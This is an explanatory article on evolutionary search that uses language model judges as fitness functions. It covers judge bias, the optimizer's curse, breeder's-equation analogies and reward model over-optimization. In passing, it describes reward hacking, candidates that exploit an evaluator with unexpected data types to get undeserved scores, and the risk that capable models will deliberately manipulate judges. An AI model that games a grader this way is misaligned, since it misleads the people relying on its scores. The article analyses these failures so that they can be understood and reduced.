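# Evolutionary search against language model judges and the exploitation of fitness functions

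## How a language model comes to act as a fitness function

Evolutionary search is a family of methods in which a program scores a set of possible solutions, discards the weak ones, makes altered copies of the rest and repeats the process. The fitness function is the part that assigns the scores. For most of the field's history, it was a formula, a simulation, test code or a person picking favourites from a screen. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, because they can take an essay or a research proposal as input and return a grade. A language model used this way is called a judge.

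Language model judges allow evolutionary search to be used on work that no formula can measure, such as stories, hypotheses or whole applications. However, a judge's score is an estimate, unlike an exact measurement such as the number of edges in a graph. A search that generates thousands of stories and keeps those with the highest scores will therefore keep some that the judge overrated.

### A search for one short story

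Suppose someone wants a good short story about a spy and a politician. The search begins with four drafts, called candidates, which together form the population. A judge scores them 4, 7, 5 and 6 out of 10. Selection keeps the drafts that scored 7 and 6. Variation then brings the population back to four by making two new drafts from the survivors, either by changing one of them (mutation) or by combining parts of both (crossover). Each round of scoring, selection and variation is a generation. If a new draft scores 8, later drafts will mostly descend from it.

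Selection pressure is the degree to which a search limits reproduction to its best-scoring candidates. Keeping one draft out of four applies more pressure than keeping two out of four, and the pressure adds up over generations.

Random changes to a text almost never improve it, so people didn't use older evolutionary programs on prose. Language models removed this obstacle before anyone used them as judges. In the simplest technique, language model crossover, the program pastes a few surviving candidates into a prompt, under a line such as "Here is a random example of", and the model continues with another text of the same kind. The new text resembles its parents and is still readable.

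A search of this kind tends to fill up with relatives of one successful draft, which is a nuisance for a user who wants a choice. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), the source of the spy and politician example, addresses this with an archive, a grid that keeps the best candidate of each kind. One side of the grid runs from romance to horror, the other from a happy ending to a tragic one. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, repeatedly picks a story from the grid at random, has the language model write a variation, and has a language model assess the new story's quality, genre and ending. It then puts the story into the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a worse one. A tragic romance therefore competes only with other tragic romances. A draft that scores 5 can survive in an empty cell while one that scores 8 is discarded because its cell already holds a 9.

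One language model writes the stories, and another judges each story's quality and genre. The genre determines which rivals a story has to beat, so an error about either genre or quality can protect a weak story.

### Score, comparison and checklist

A judge can grade one candidate at a time and return a number. The story search prompts the judge with a yes-or-no question about whether the text is a good story on the topic, and computes the score from the logarithm of the probability of one answer relative to the other. This gives a finer scale than the answer alone, since two drafts that both earn a "yes" can differ in how probable the "yes" was. Reward models, which developers train on human preferences, also give a text a numerical score, but they don't need written instructions.

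Other searches show the judge two candidates and ask which is better. *EvoSci* (2026), a system that generates research ideas, uses a prompt stating that a top AI conference accepted one of the two ideas and rejected the other. The winner gets a point, and the ideas are ranked by their points after five rounds. The paper justifies this method by citing earlier studies in which comparisons matched expert judgement better than absolute scores did. However, n candidates form n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so comparing every pair among twenty ideas would take 190 comparisons. The ranking is also only relative, so an idea can rank first even if all the ideas are bad.

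With a checklist, a person or, often, another language model first splits the task into requirements, and the judge marks each as met or not met. The share of requirements met becomes the fitness. Judging whether a chart has a title is much easier than judging whether the chart is good, so the verdicts should vary less between scorings. But a requirement that nobody wrote down has no influence on which candidates survive.

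In all three arrangements, the judge can also write criticism, which the program can pass to the model that produces the next variation.

### The score and what it stands for

True quality is what the person running the search wants, as careful human judgement or an objective test would measure it. The judge's score is an estimate of it. Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, deliberately separated the two. Their search rewrites the program that controls a shopping agent in WebShop, a simulated online store that computes a reward for each purchase. They withheld this reward from the search, used a judge with a fixed rubric to choose among the rewritten programs, and checked the true rewards afterwards. The mean true reward rose from 0.31 for the unevolved program to 0.70 after 40 rounds.

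That judge was inaccurate, missing the real reward by 0.225 on average, yet the program it selected fell only 0.008 short of the best program the search had generated. Teng and colleagues explain that this can happen because selection depends on the order of the candidates' average scores, so an error that affects all candidates alike does no harm. Errors that favour some candidates over others are more worrying because they can change that order.

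Such errors are either noise or bias. Judge noise varies when the same judge scores the same candidate again, so averaging repeated scores removes much of it. Judge bias is the judge overvaluing or undervaluing some feature, such as length, every time. A judge exploit is a feature that raises the judge's score without raising true quality. Over-optimization is the stage at which the judge's score still rises while true quality stalls or falls.

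Both halves of the problem have older names, Goodhart's law and reward hacking. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) quotes Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as an AI system satisfying the letter of a task without solving it as its designers wanted.

When the judge's score is the only measure available during a search, over-optimization looks the same as real progress. For example, Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes biomedical hypotheses, runs a tournament in which a language model compares hypotheses in pairs. The results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, as in chess, where a win raises a player's rating, and raises it more if the opponent is strong. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*,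 report that over 203 research goals the ratings climbed steadily as the system used more computation, with no sign of levelling off. They also note that the rating is automatic and not based on independent ground truth.

Their outside evidence is weaker. Experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 research goals, and Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. The average across four ranked systems must be 2.5, so this is a narrow lead on a small sample. The laboratory results are more impressive. Oncologists chose five existing drugs from the system's thirty top-ranked suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five reduced the viability of cancer cells in a dish. This is evidence that the suggestions were more than persuasive text. But nobody tested the low-rated hypotheses in the laboratory, so it is unknown whether the highest-rated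 ones were better than those the system had a few hours earlier.

### From human breeders to language model judges

The first fitness function for matters of taste was a person. In interactive evolution, a program shows a user a handful of pictures or melodies, the user picks which ones to breed from, and the program produces variations of them. Richard Dawkins bred computer-drawn creatures this way in 1986, and the website PicBreeder later let the public breed abstract images. The method is limited because people tire after a few dozen choices, which keeps populations small and runs short.

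*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) replaced the human selector with a neural network. The fitness function was an image classifier's confidence that a picture belonged to a class, and the archive had one cell for each class. On PicBreeder, human selection had produced pictures that both people and classifiers recognized. Using the same image encoding but selecting with a classifier for handwritten digits, the search produced patterns within a few generations that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence but that people could not recognize as digits. With a classifier for photographs, the median confidence over 1,000 classes reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about the level that natural photographs get, though most of the images were again unrecognizable.

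The pictures had some features of the classes they were evolved to match. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" had orange and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues infer that evolution had to produce only the features that distinguish a class from other classes, not the whole object. An image classifier is far cruder than a present-day language model, and the network in the experiment had learned only to tell photographs apart, not to recognize when a picture showed nothing. Still, the experiment has all the parts of the later problem with language model judges: a learned evaluator that does well on ordinary inputs, a search that selects on its output, and results that a human would reject.

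The next successes avoided the difficulty by scoring with code. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, had a language model write short Python programs, ran each one and scored the output. One problem was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. Anyone can check such a result by counting. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) recounts that FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496.

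AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, evolves whole files of code rather than a single function, and needs thousands of samples from a language model rather than millions. The results in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) include a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied the system to 67 mathematical problems. In their description, a language model generates variations and a deterministic piece of code evaluates them. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to customers, and Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* also requires one deterministic number for the search to maximize, along with error logs that go into later prompts.

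Candidates can also exploit evaluators written in code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that candidates in AlphaEvolve have sometimes returned an unexpected data type that caused the evaluation function to give them an undeserved high score. However, users with coded evaluators can add a stricter test at the end. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the search uses floating-point arithmetic to lower a theoretical bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. A separate program then recomputes the final result in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

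Novikov and colleagues note that because AlphaEvolve relies on coded tests, tasks without an automatic test fall outside its scope. Some desirable properties of a program, such as simplicity, are also hard to express in an evaluation function, so AlphaEvolve can ask a separate language model to grade them and add the grade to the other scores. This grade only supplements the coded test. A more radical step is to drop the coded test and rely on the language model's judgment alone.

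### A complete loop with nothing but a judge

In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) took that step with MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution), a system that uses the checklist form of judging and divides the work among three language model agents.

A decomposer agent turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements r₁ to rₖ. For a chart, these might include being a scatter plot and having a title. A creator agent then writes the initial population of four candidates. The system converts each candidate into something a judge can examine, for example by running the code and saving the image. It drops any candidate that fails to run.

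The judge agent goes through the list and gives each requirement a verdict vᵢ of 1 if the candidate meets it and 0 if it does not. It also writes a criticism that explains what is missing. The fitness is the average of the verdicts:

fitness = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k

A chart that meets three out of five requirements has a fitness of 0.6. The best candidates pass into the next generation unchanged, and the top half of the population, two out of four, become parents. The creator receives each parent with the judge's criticism and writes a repaired version. The loop ends after three rounds, or earlier if a candidate meets every requirement.

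The formula weighs every requirement equally, so a chart with the wrong data can have the same fitness as a chart without a title. It also gives full credit for each requirement met, even when others are not, so a search can raise its average a good deal without ever finishing a task.

The written criticism makes this search much more directed than classical evolution, in which each mutation is a blind guess. In MADE, the creator gets a description of what the judge found lacking and writes the next candidate to address it. When Zhao and colleagues passed on only the numerical scores, the final result on a chart-drawing benchmark fell from 59.85 to 54.30 out of 100. Sound criticism leads to a better chart faster, but if the judge has a bias, its criticism carries that bias directly into the next candidate, and the search doesn't have to find it by chance.

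The paper acknowledges that evolution might produce solutions that "merely cater to LLM biases", but its test of the judge measures repeatability. The judge scored the same charts several times in each of two tests, one at a setting that makes its output more random and the other with noise added to the images. The agreement between single ratings, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, was 0.895 and 0.933, which shows that judge noise was low. This test can't detect a consistent bias, because a judge that gave every over-decorated chart ten points too many would do just as well on it.

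### Who graded the results

Zhao and colleagues ran MADE on four benchmarks. The creator was gpt-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model from OpenAI, and the judge was the stronger gpt-4o.

| Benchmark and measure | Before | After MADE | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGen (reasoning, planning and other abilities), score from 1 to 5 | 4.28, single attempt | 4.90 | MADE's judge agent |
| MatPlotBench (charts), similarity to a reference image, 0 to 100 | 46.20, single attempt | 59.85 | MADE's judge agent |
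| InfoBench hard set, answers that meet every constraint | 72%, single attempt | 95% | not named |
| DevAI (software), requirements met, counting prerequisites | 48.49%, best of initial population | 61.92% | not named |
| DevAI, tasks fully solved | 3.64%, best of initial population | 1.82% | not named |

On BigGen, the agent that graded the final answers had also given the verdicts that decided which answers survived. The rise to 4.90, close to the maximum, is good evidence that the loop can produce answers that gpt-4o rates highly, but it doesn't measure how much the answers improved. The natural way to measure that would have been a held-out judge, one whose scores never influence selection. The chart benchmark has a milder form of the same weakness, because its judge compares the result with a fixed reference image.

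The result on DevAI, a public benchmark of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements, may be weaker evidence than it first appears. MADE scored 61.9%, against 39.9% for GPT-Pilot, the best of the three existing systems in the comparison. The scores for those three systems are identical to ones that Zhuge and colleagues published when they introduced the benchmark. Their paper contains several sets of results, and the matching set comes from an AI agent that grades each project by opening its files and checking each requirement.

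Human experts had examined the same outputs. Three of them spent 86.5 hours in all, much of it arguing until they agreed, and concluded that GPT-Pilot met 28.96% of the requirements once prerequisites counted. The AI agent grader in MADE's comparison put the figure at 39.89%, while a simpler language model judge working from the same material put it at 4.09%. The agent grader was much closer to the experts on the other two systems, where it was 1 to 2 points too low, so MADE's result can't be corrected by subtracting a constant.

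Zhao and colleagues do not say what graded their own DevAI runs. If it was the same kind of agent, the comparison with GPT-Pilot is at least like for like, although one side may be off by 11 points. If it was MADE's own judge, the 61.9% has the same standing as the BigGen score. They also do not explain how the decomposer's list of requirements relates to the 365 that the benchmark supplies. If the search selected on the same list used to grade it, it had the test criteria in advance.

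The rise from 48.5% to 61.9% within MADE is easier to interpret than the gap to GPT-Pilot, since both figures come from the same system and presumably the same grader. The starting figure is the score of the best of four initial candidates, so it already reflects best-of-n selection, which draws n candidates once and keeps the highest scorer. Three rounds of evolution added 13 points. A real improvement of this size is plausible because the creator was a weak model, the judge was a stronger one, and a list of concrete defects is useful to any programmer. The search was also very small, with four candidates and three rounds producing perhaps a dozen attempts per task. This leaves little room for over-optimization compared with the thousands of samples in an AlphaEvolve run.

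Over the same three rounds, the share of fully solved tasks fell from 3.64% to 1.82%, or from two tasks to one in a set of 55. The change is too small to support a conclusion, but it is odd. MADE copies its best candidate forward unchanged and stops when a candidate meets every requirement, so a task the search judge counts as solved should stay solved. If both figures come from the same runs, the search judge and whatever produced the final table gave different verdicts on at least one program, because of noise, a different list of requirements or a different model. The grader may also have been wrong to count the first two tasks as solved. On GPT-Pilot's programs, the AI grader counted three solved tasks where the human experts found one.

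## Why selection enlarges a judge's errors

Even if a judge's errors average out to zero over a whole population, it will overrate the candidates that a search keeps. The search keeps candidates with high scores, and a candidate is more likely to get a high score when the judge errs in its favour. The survivors are therefore both better and more overrated than average.

### The three parts of a score

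Write the score of a candidate as

S = Q + B + e

Q is true quality on the judge's scale. B is judge bias, the amount by which the candidate's average score over many scorings exceeds Q. The rest of the score, e, is judge noise. Since selection depends only on the ranking, it is simplest to measure each part relative to its population average, so that each averages zero.

Suppose the three parts are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality, 0.5 for bias and 0.5 for noise. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent parts add, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.225. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 candidates is expected to score 2.51 × 1.225, or about 3.07, above the mean.

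Each part contributes to a high score in proportion to its variance:

expected Q, given S = S × variance of Q / variance of S

Quality has two thirds of the variance, so it accounts for 2.05 of the top scorer's 3.07. Bias and noise account for 0.51 each. A candidate picked at random has an expected bias of zero, while the top scorer's expected bias is one standard deviation above zero.

Selection is still worthwhile in this example. The winner is two standard deviations better than a typical candidate, and an error-free judge would have raised that only to 2.51. A larger population also helps, since the winner among 1,000 candidates would have an expected quality of 2.65. But the overstatement would also grow, from 1.02 to 1.32.

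Language model judges are less accurate at picking the best of several answers than at comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges for AI research agents using best-of-n selection, without evolution. The judges were less accurate when they had to pick a verified answer from among four to seven faulty alternatives than when they compared it with just one. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because each additional alternative gives the judge another chance to overrate a faulty answer.

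### What the next generation inherits

Best-of-n sampling stops once it has picked a winner. An evolutionary search makes variations of the winner and scores those too, which separates the judge's bias from its random error. If the judge overvalues a confident tone and the parent has one, its offspring will probably have one too and be overrated for the same reason. Random error in the parent's score isn't passed on, because nothing in the text caused it and each offspring's score has its own random error.

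Suppose the offspring are on average as good and as overrated as their parent. Their average score is then 2.56, made up of 2.05 in quality and 0.51 in bias, because the parent's 0.51 of noise does not carry over. If the offspring vary around that average as widely as the first population did, selecting the next winner adds the same amounts of quality, bias and noise again. After ten such rounds, the winner has an expected quality of 20.5 and its expected bias has accumulated to 5.1, while its expected noise is still 0.5.

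Plant and animal breeders use the same arithmetic. The breeder's equation, which Firmat and Litrico (2022), in *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance*, give in several equivalent forms, is

R = h² × D

The selection differential D is how far the selected parents' average exceeds the population's average. The response R is how far their offspring's average exceeds it. The heritability h² is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genes that parents pass on. If a cow gives a lot of milk partly because of good pasture, her daughters' milk yield will be nearer the average than hers.

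In the search, the trait is the judge's score. Its heritability is (1 + 0.25) / 1.5 = 0.83, and 0.83 × 3.07 gives the 2.56 above. The heritability is higher than the two thirds that quality contributes because bias is heritable too. Scores from a judge with no noise and a severe bias would have a heritability of 1 and would rise reliably from one generation to the next.

Russell Lande's version of the equation, Δz = Gβ, covers several traits at once. Δz lists the change in each trait's average, and β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait. G is a table with each trait's heritable variance on the diagonal. Its other entries are covariances, which measure how far two traits vary together. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* splits the change in a trait into a direct response, from selection on the trait itself, and an indirect response,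 from selection on traits that vary with it.

With quality and bias as the two traits, selection acts equally strongly on both, because a point of either adds one point to the score. Lande's equation then becomes

change in quality = β × (variance of Q + covariance of Q and B)

change in bias = β × (variance of B + covariance of Q and B)

where β is the selection differential divided by the variance of the scores, or 3.07 / 1.5 = 2.05. With a covariance of zero, the two lines give the familiar 2.05 and 0.51. Breeders know the indirect response as a nuisance, since selecting for one trait can drag an unwanted one along. In a judged search, the unwanted trait is part of the score itself.

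### Where the breeding analogy is loose

The simple equation assumes that offspring equal their parents on average. *An exact form of the breeder's equation* adds terms for transmission bias, a systematic difference between parents and offspring. This bias matters a great deal for language models because, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, the model sees the parents and tries to write something better. The researchers ran evolutionary searches with 15 language models on eight tasks, all with coded fitness functions. The best-performing models made frequent small improvements and concentrated on an ever narrower region of similar solutions. How often a model reached a new best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as how well it solved the task unaided.

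If a judge replaced the coded test, this skill would presumably find gains in B as well as in Q. Being good at finding the next small gain in score does not by itself lead a model to favor gains in quality, though its instructions or its own taste may.

The offspring can also be worse than their parents. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this in an evolutionary loop. In each generation, a small language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on their parent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Selection has to make up for this loss before it produces any gain.

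Noise can also pass to the next generation through the judge's written criticism, which has no equivalent in breeding. If MADE's judge overlooks a chart's title in one scoring and its criticism lists the title as missing, the next version may have a second title, which remains after the error in the score is gone.

Finally, the equation describes change over only one or a few generations. Walsh (2016) warns in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* that a population's initial genetic variances lose essentially all their predictive power over the long run, because selection changes them.

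### The late stage

The ratio of four parts quality to one part bias in the first example depends on the candidates differing a lot in quality. They probably do at the beginning, when some drafts are incoherent and others are decent. After many generations, all the drafts descend from good ones, the obvious defects are gone, and most further changes make little difference to a careful reader. But one more subheading or a more emphatic conclusion may still raise the judge's score as much as before.

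If the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.2 while those of bias and noise remain at 0.5, the variance of the scores is 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.54. Quality accounts for only 7% of this variance. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates exceeds the average score by 1.84. Quality contributes 0.14 of that margin, and bias and noise contribute 0.85 each.

The judge's errors are the same size as they were at the start, but the differences it has to detect have shrunk. The gain in score has fallen from 3.07 to 1.84, which looks like an ordinary slowdown, even though the gain in quality has fallen by 93%.

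Quality still rises a little in this calculation. But if each variation also lowers quality by an average of 0.3, as Hu and Tang's harmful rewrites suggest it might, there is a net loss of 0.16 per generation, while the judge's scores keep rising. Hu and Tang derive the extreme case, in which all new versions are equally harmful and the program scores each generation on fresh test items. Every accepted change then appears to be an improvement, while true performance steadily falls. Generating more candidates speeds up the decline, because it raises the chance that one of them scores high enough by luck to be accepted.

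### Lucky survivors and the optimizer's curse

Decision theorists described the noise part of this problem before language models existed. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered someone who estimates the value of several options, such as investment projects, and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

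*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, or it would not have been chosen, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the truly best option's does, an amount that averages zero.

If the options are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler first reported a disappointment of 0.22, but they corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

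An evolutionary search makes this choice in every generation, and it can also preserve the judge's mistakes. Many programs copy the best candidate forward with its old score, and an archive stores a score for each cell. A draft that deserves a 7 but once got a 9 then keeps its place until another draft scores above 9. In small populations, this can shut out better drafts.

The obvious remedy is to rescore survivors alongside their offspring. In the first example, rescoring the winner would give 2.56 on average instead of 3.07. Averaging several scorings before selection is better because it prevents some of the mistaken choices. The table shows the expected composition of the best of 100 with the original noise and with enough repeated scorings to remove it.

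| Situation | Score | Quality | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, one scoring | 3.07 | 2.05 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Early, noise removed | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Late, one scoring | 1.84 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Late, noise removed | 1.35 | 0.19 | 1.16 | 0 |

Removing the noise increases the gains in quality and bias by the same proportion, because selection that used to favor lucky scores now acts on these two stable parts. This is worthwhile early in a search. Late in a search, it raises the gain per generation by 0.05 for quality and 0.31 for bias.

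Smith and Winkler propose combining the estimates with a prior expectation of what such options are worth. In the example, this means multiplying the winning score by two thirds, which turns 3.07 into the correct 2.05. The correction works against bias as well as noise if the variances are known. Ben-Haim asks where those distributions would come from, which is a serious objection for judge bias because estimating its variance requires measurements of true quality. When all candidates have the same prior and the same error variance, the correction makes the winner's score more accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged.

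### What fresh test items can remove

Hu and Tang's experiments show how large these effects can be. They scored answers with a fixed rule rather than a language model judge, and the error came from using few test questions. In the main experiment, the loop reused the same questions in every generation, and they checked the results on 600 others. The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the loop with 16 questions reported a gain of 12.5 points, while accuracy on the other questions fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

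The formula for the optimizer's curse predicted an average error of 9.0 points for a first accepted change with 16 questions, close to the observed 9.1, but it was several points off on individual tasks. It also does not cover the later growth in the overstatement, which reached 13.6 points over 11 to 20 generations.

That growth makes sense if reused questions act more like a bias than noise. An instruction that happens to suit those 16 questions will suit them again at the next scoring, and its descendants will inherit the advantage, so rescoring on the same questions would not reveal the error. Hu and Tang instead scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used. This removed the average overstatement and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that the top-scoring option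 has probably benefited from luck, and that ordinary confidence intervals around its score can be too optimistic.

Asking a language model judge again with the same prompt removes only the randomness in its answers. The judge's preferences stay the same, so this is like repeating the same 16 questions.

More accurate reporting of scores also did not necessarily improve results. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a change, including one that confirmed each winner on a second half of the questions, but none reliably beat keeping the highest scorer over a whole run. In a small trial of three runs, drawing new questions for every generation did not raise the final accuracy either. This may be because a survivor's score, inflated by luck, sets a high bar that keeps out harmful changes along with good ones.

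### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

This distinction determines how much comfort to take from the repeatability of MADE's judge. The figures that Zhao and colleagues reported for single ratings, 0.895 with more random answers and 0.933 with noisy images, are intraclass correlations. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between candidates. In the notation above, it is

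(variance of Q + variance of B) / (variance of Q + variance of B + variance of e)

Averaging ten ratings raised the first figure to 0.988, and averaging five raised the second to 0.986, so repeated scoring removes most of the little noise this judge has.

Quality and bias enter the formula in the same way, so the result is compatible with very different judges, which no number of repeated ratings could distinguish. For example, two judges could both have scores with a total variance of 1 and an intraclass correlation of 0.895. If the first judge's stable variance is all quality, quality contributes 2.24 of the 2.51 points scored by the best of 100. If the second judge's stable variance is 0.2 from quality and 0.695 from bias, quality contributes 0.50 points to the winner's score and bias contributes 1.74.

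Even as a measure of noise, the intraclass correlation applies only to candidates that vary as much as those in the test. It falls from 0.83 in the first example to 0.54 in the late stage because the stable differences between candidates have shrunk, although the judge has not changed.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the judge's ratings varied less for charts with higher average scores. The correlation was −0.57 with noisy images and a statistically uncertain −0.44 with the more random setting. They take this as a reassuring sign that the judge is most reliable on good work. The scale may partly explain the pattern, since scores near the maximum have little room to vary. In either case, less noise among the highest-scoring candidates makes selection between them depend more on quality and bias, and late in a search it could depend mostly on bias.

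### When true quality falls

When a judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample never lowers expected quality, but real measurements have shown quality falling. The classic measurements, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), come from best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, not evolutionary search. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the model that writes the answers.

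Gao and colleagues needed more measurements than they could afford to collect from human raters, so they used a large reward model instead and defined true quality by its preferences. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized answers against the smaller models. At first, the answers' scores rose on both the small and large models. As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell.

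They described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimized answers have moved from what the original model would write. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, about 3.6 for n = 100. The true scores followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the losses grow. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks when d = α / 2β. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Quality peaked higher with larger reward models and more training data. When a larger model wrote the answers, quality started higher, but the amount of over-optimization was about the same.

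In their paper, they give the variance formula from the first example and note that it can't produce a decline. So something in the simple model must be wrong, and there are at least three candidates.

**Quality and bias can be correlated.** Padding an essay lowers its quality, Q, but may raise its score by increasing the judge's bias, B. This trade-off makes the covariance in Lande's equation negative, and selection lowers quality once the covariance is larger in size than the variance of quality. With a correlation of −0.8, selecting the highest-scoring of 100 candidates raises quality by 1.80 in the early example. In the late example, it lowers quality by 0.16 and raises bias by 0.69. The judge and the trade-off are the same in both examples, and quality falls in the late one only because the candidates have become more alike in quality.

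Even when a judge's scores correlate positively with quality, selecting for higher scores may not improve quality. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers also tend to be long. A judge that rewards length will rank such answers quite well, but a search that uses its scores can make answers longer without making them more informative.

**Errors can have heavy tails**, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one candidate in a hundred has a feature for which the judge adds 6 points regardless of quality, and everything else is as in the first example. The chance that at least one candidate has the feature is 10% among ten candidates and 63% among a hundred. A candidate with the feature nearly always wins, although its quality is usually close to average. Going from the best of ten to the best of a hundred raises the winner's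 expected score from about 2.3 to 5.1 and lowers its expected quality from about 1.1 to 0.9.

In an evolutionary search, the offspring would inherit the feature. Once every candidate has it, it no longer affects the ranking, and selection can favor quality again until another such feature appears. But the whole population now descends from a mediocre candidate.

There is little direct evidence on the tails of judges' errors. Hu and Tang found that the normal formula overstated how much of a winner's advantage was real when the true effects of rewrites had heavy tails. Using the actual distribution roughly halved the formula's average error, from 0.064 to 0.034. Those tails came from occasional disastrous rewrites, not from errors in scoring. In breeding, *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) shows that the simple equation also relies strongly on a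 normal distribution of the parents' genes.

People measure the size of a judge's bias on ordinary texts, but a search can produce very different ones. Within the usual range of lengths, longer answers may always be better, so a reward model learns to favor length. Beyond that range, longer answers stop being better, but the model still rewards them. Gao and colleagues consider this the main cause of the decline in their curves, and mention that in other experiments optimized models produced very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In an older and more extreme example, an image classifier labelled unrecognizable pictures with near certainty.

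### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues studied GPT-3-era models and used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. Their results therefore could not reveal a mistake that the reward model shared with human raters, or a human preference it had missed. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites other researchers who found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

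Their own contribution concerns the height of the peak. Gao and colleagues had seen that more preference data helped but found no clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues prove that, when quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gain over an average answer is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, M is the number of comparisons available, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, K, reflects how hard the process selects. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. The best possible use of the data is therefore to find the top answer among those 2M, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

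To test the law, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the standard of true quality and trained much smaller ones on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest quality reached rose in line with √(ln M), which fitted far better than M or √M. For the smallest reward model, the data could not distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. Under either law, each further improvement requires several times as much data as the last.

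A search should therefore become more intense only as its evaluator becomes better informed. For best-of-n, K is roughly ln n, so the useful number of candidates grows about in proportion to the number of comparisons. A general-purpose language model used as a judge has no count of comparisons for the task at hand, so we can't use the formula to decide when to stop. The limit still applies, because more candidates can't supply information about quality that the judge lacks.

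Gao and colleagues also left out deliberate manipulation because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak for it. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it. A search like MADE could make such manipulation easier because it passes the judge's criticism to the model that writes the next candidate.

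## What language model judges over-reward

Researchers can find many of a judge's biases before running a search against it. They usually make two versions of an answer that differ in one feature, such as length or tone, and compare their scores. If the feature doesn't make the answer better, the difference in score is bias.

Most of the precise measurements come from reward models, which take little compute to run. General-purpose language models prompted to grade have several of the same biases, but not necessarily to the same degree.

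### Isolating one feature

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, give this method an exact form. For a feature A, such as bold text, a language model rewrites each sampled answer twice, once to include A and once to leave it out, changing as little else as it can. The reward model's bias towards A is

R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

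over many prompts and answers. A positive R(A) isn't necessarily a fault, because some features do improve an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore showed the same pairs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, as a substitute for human readers. J(A) is the share of pairs in which Claude prefers the version with A, with ties counting as half. They call A a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below one half.

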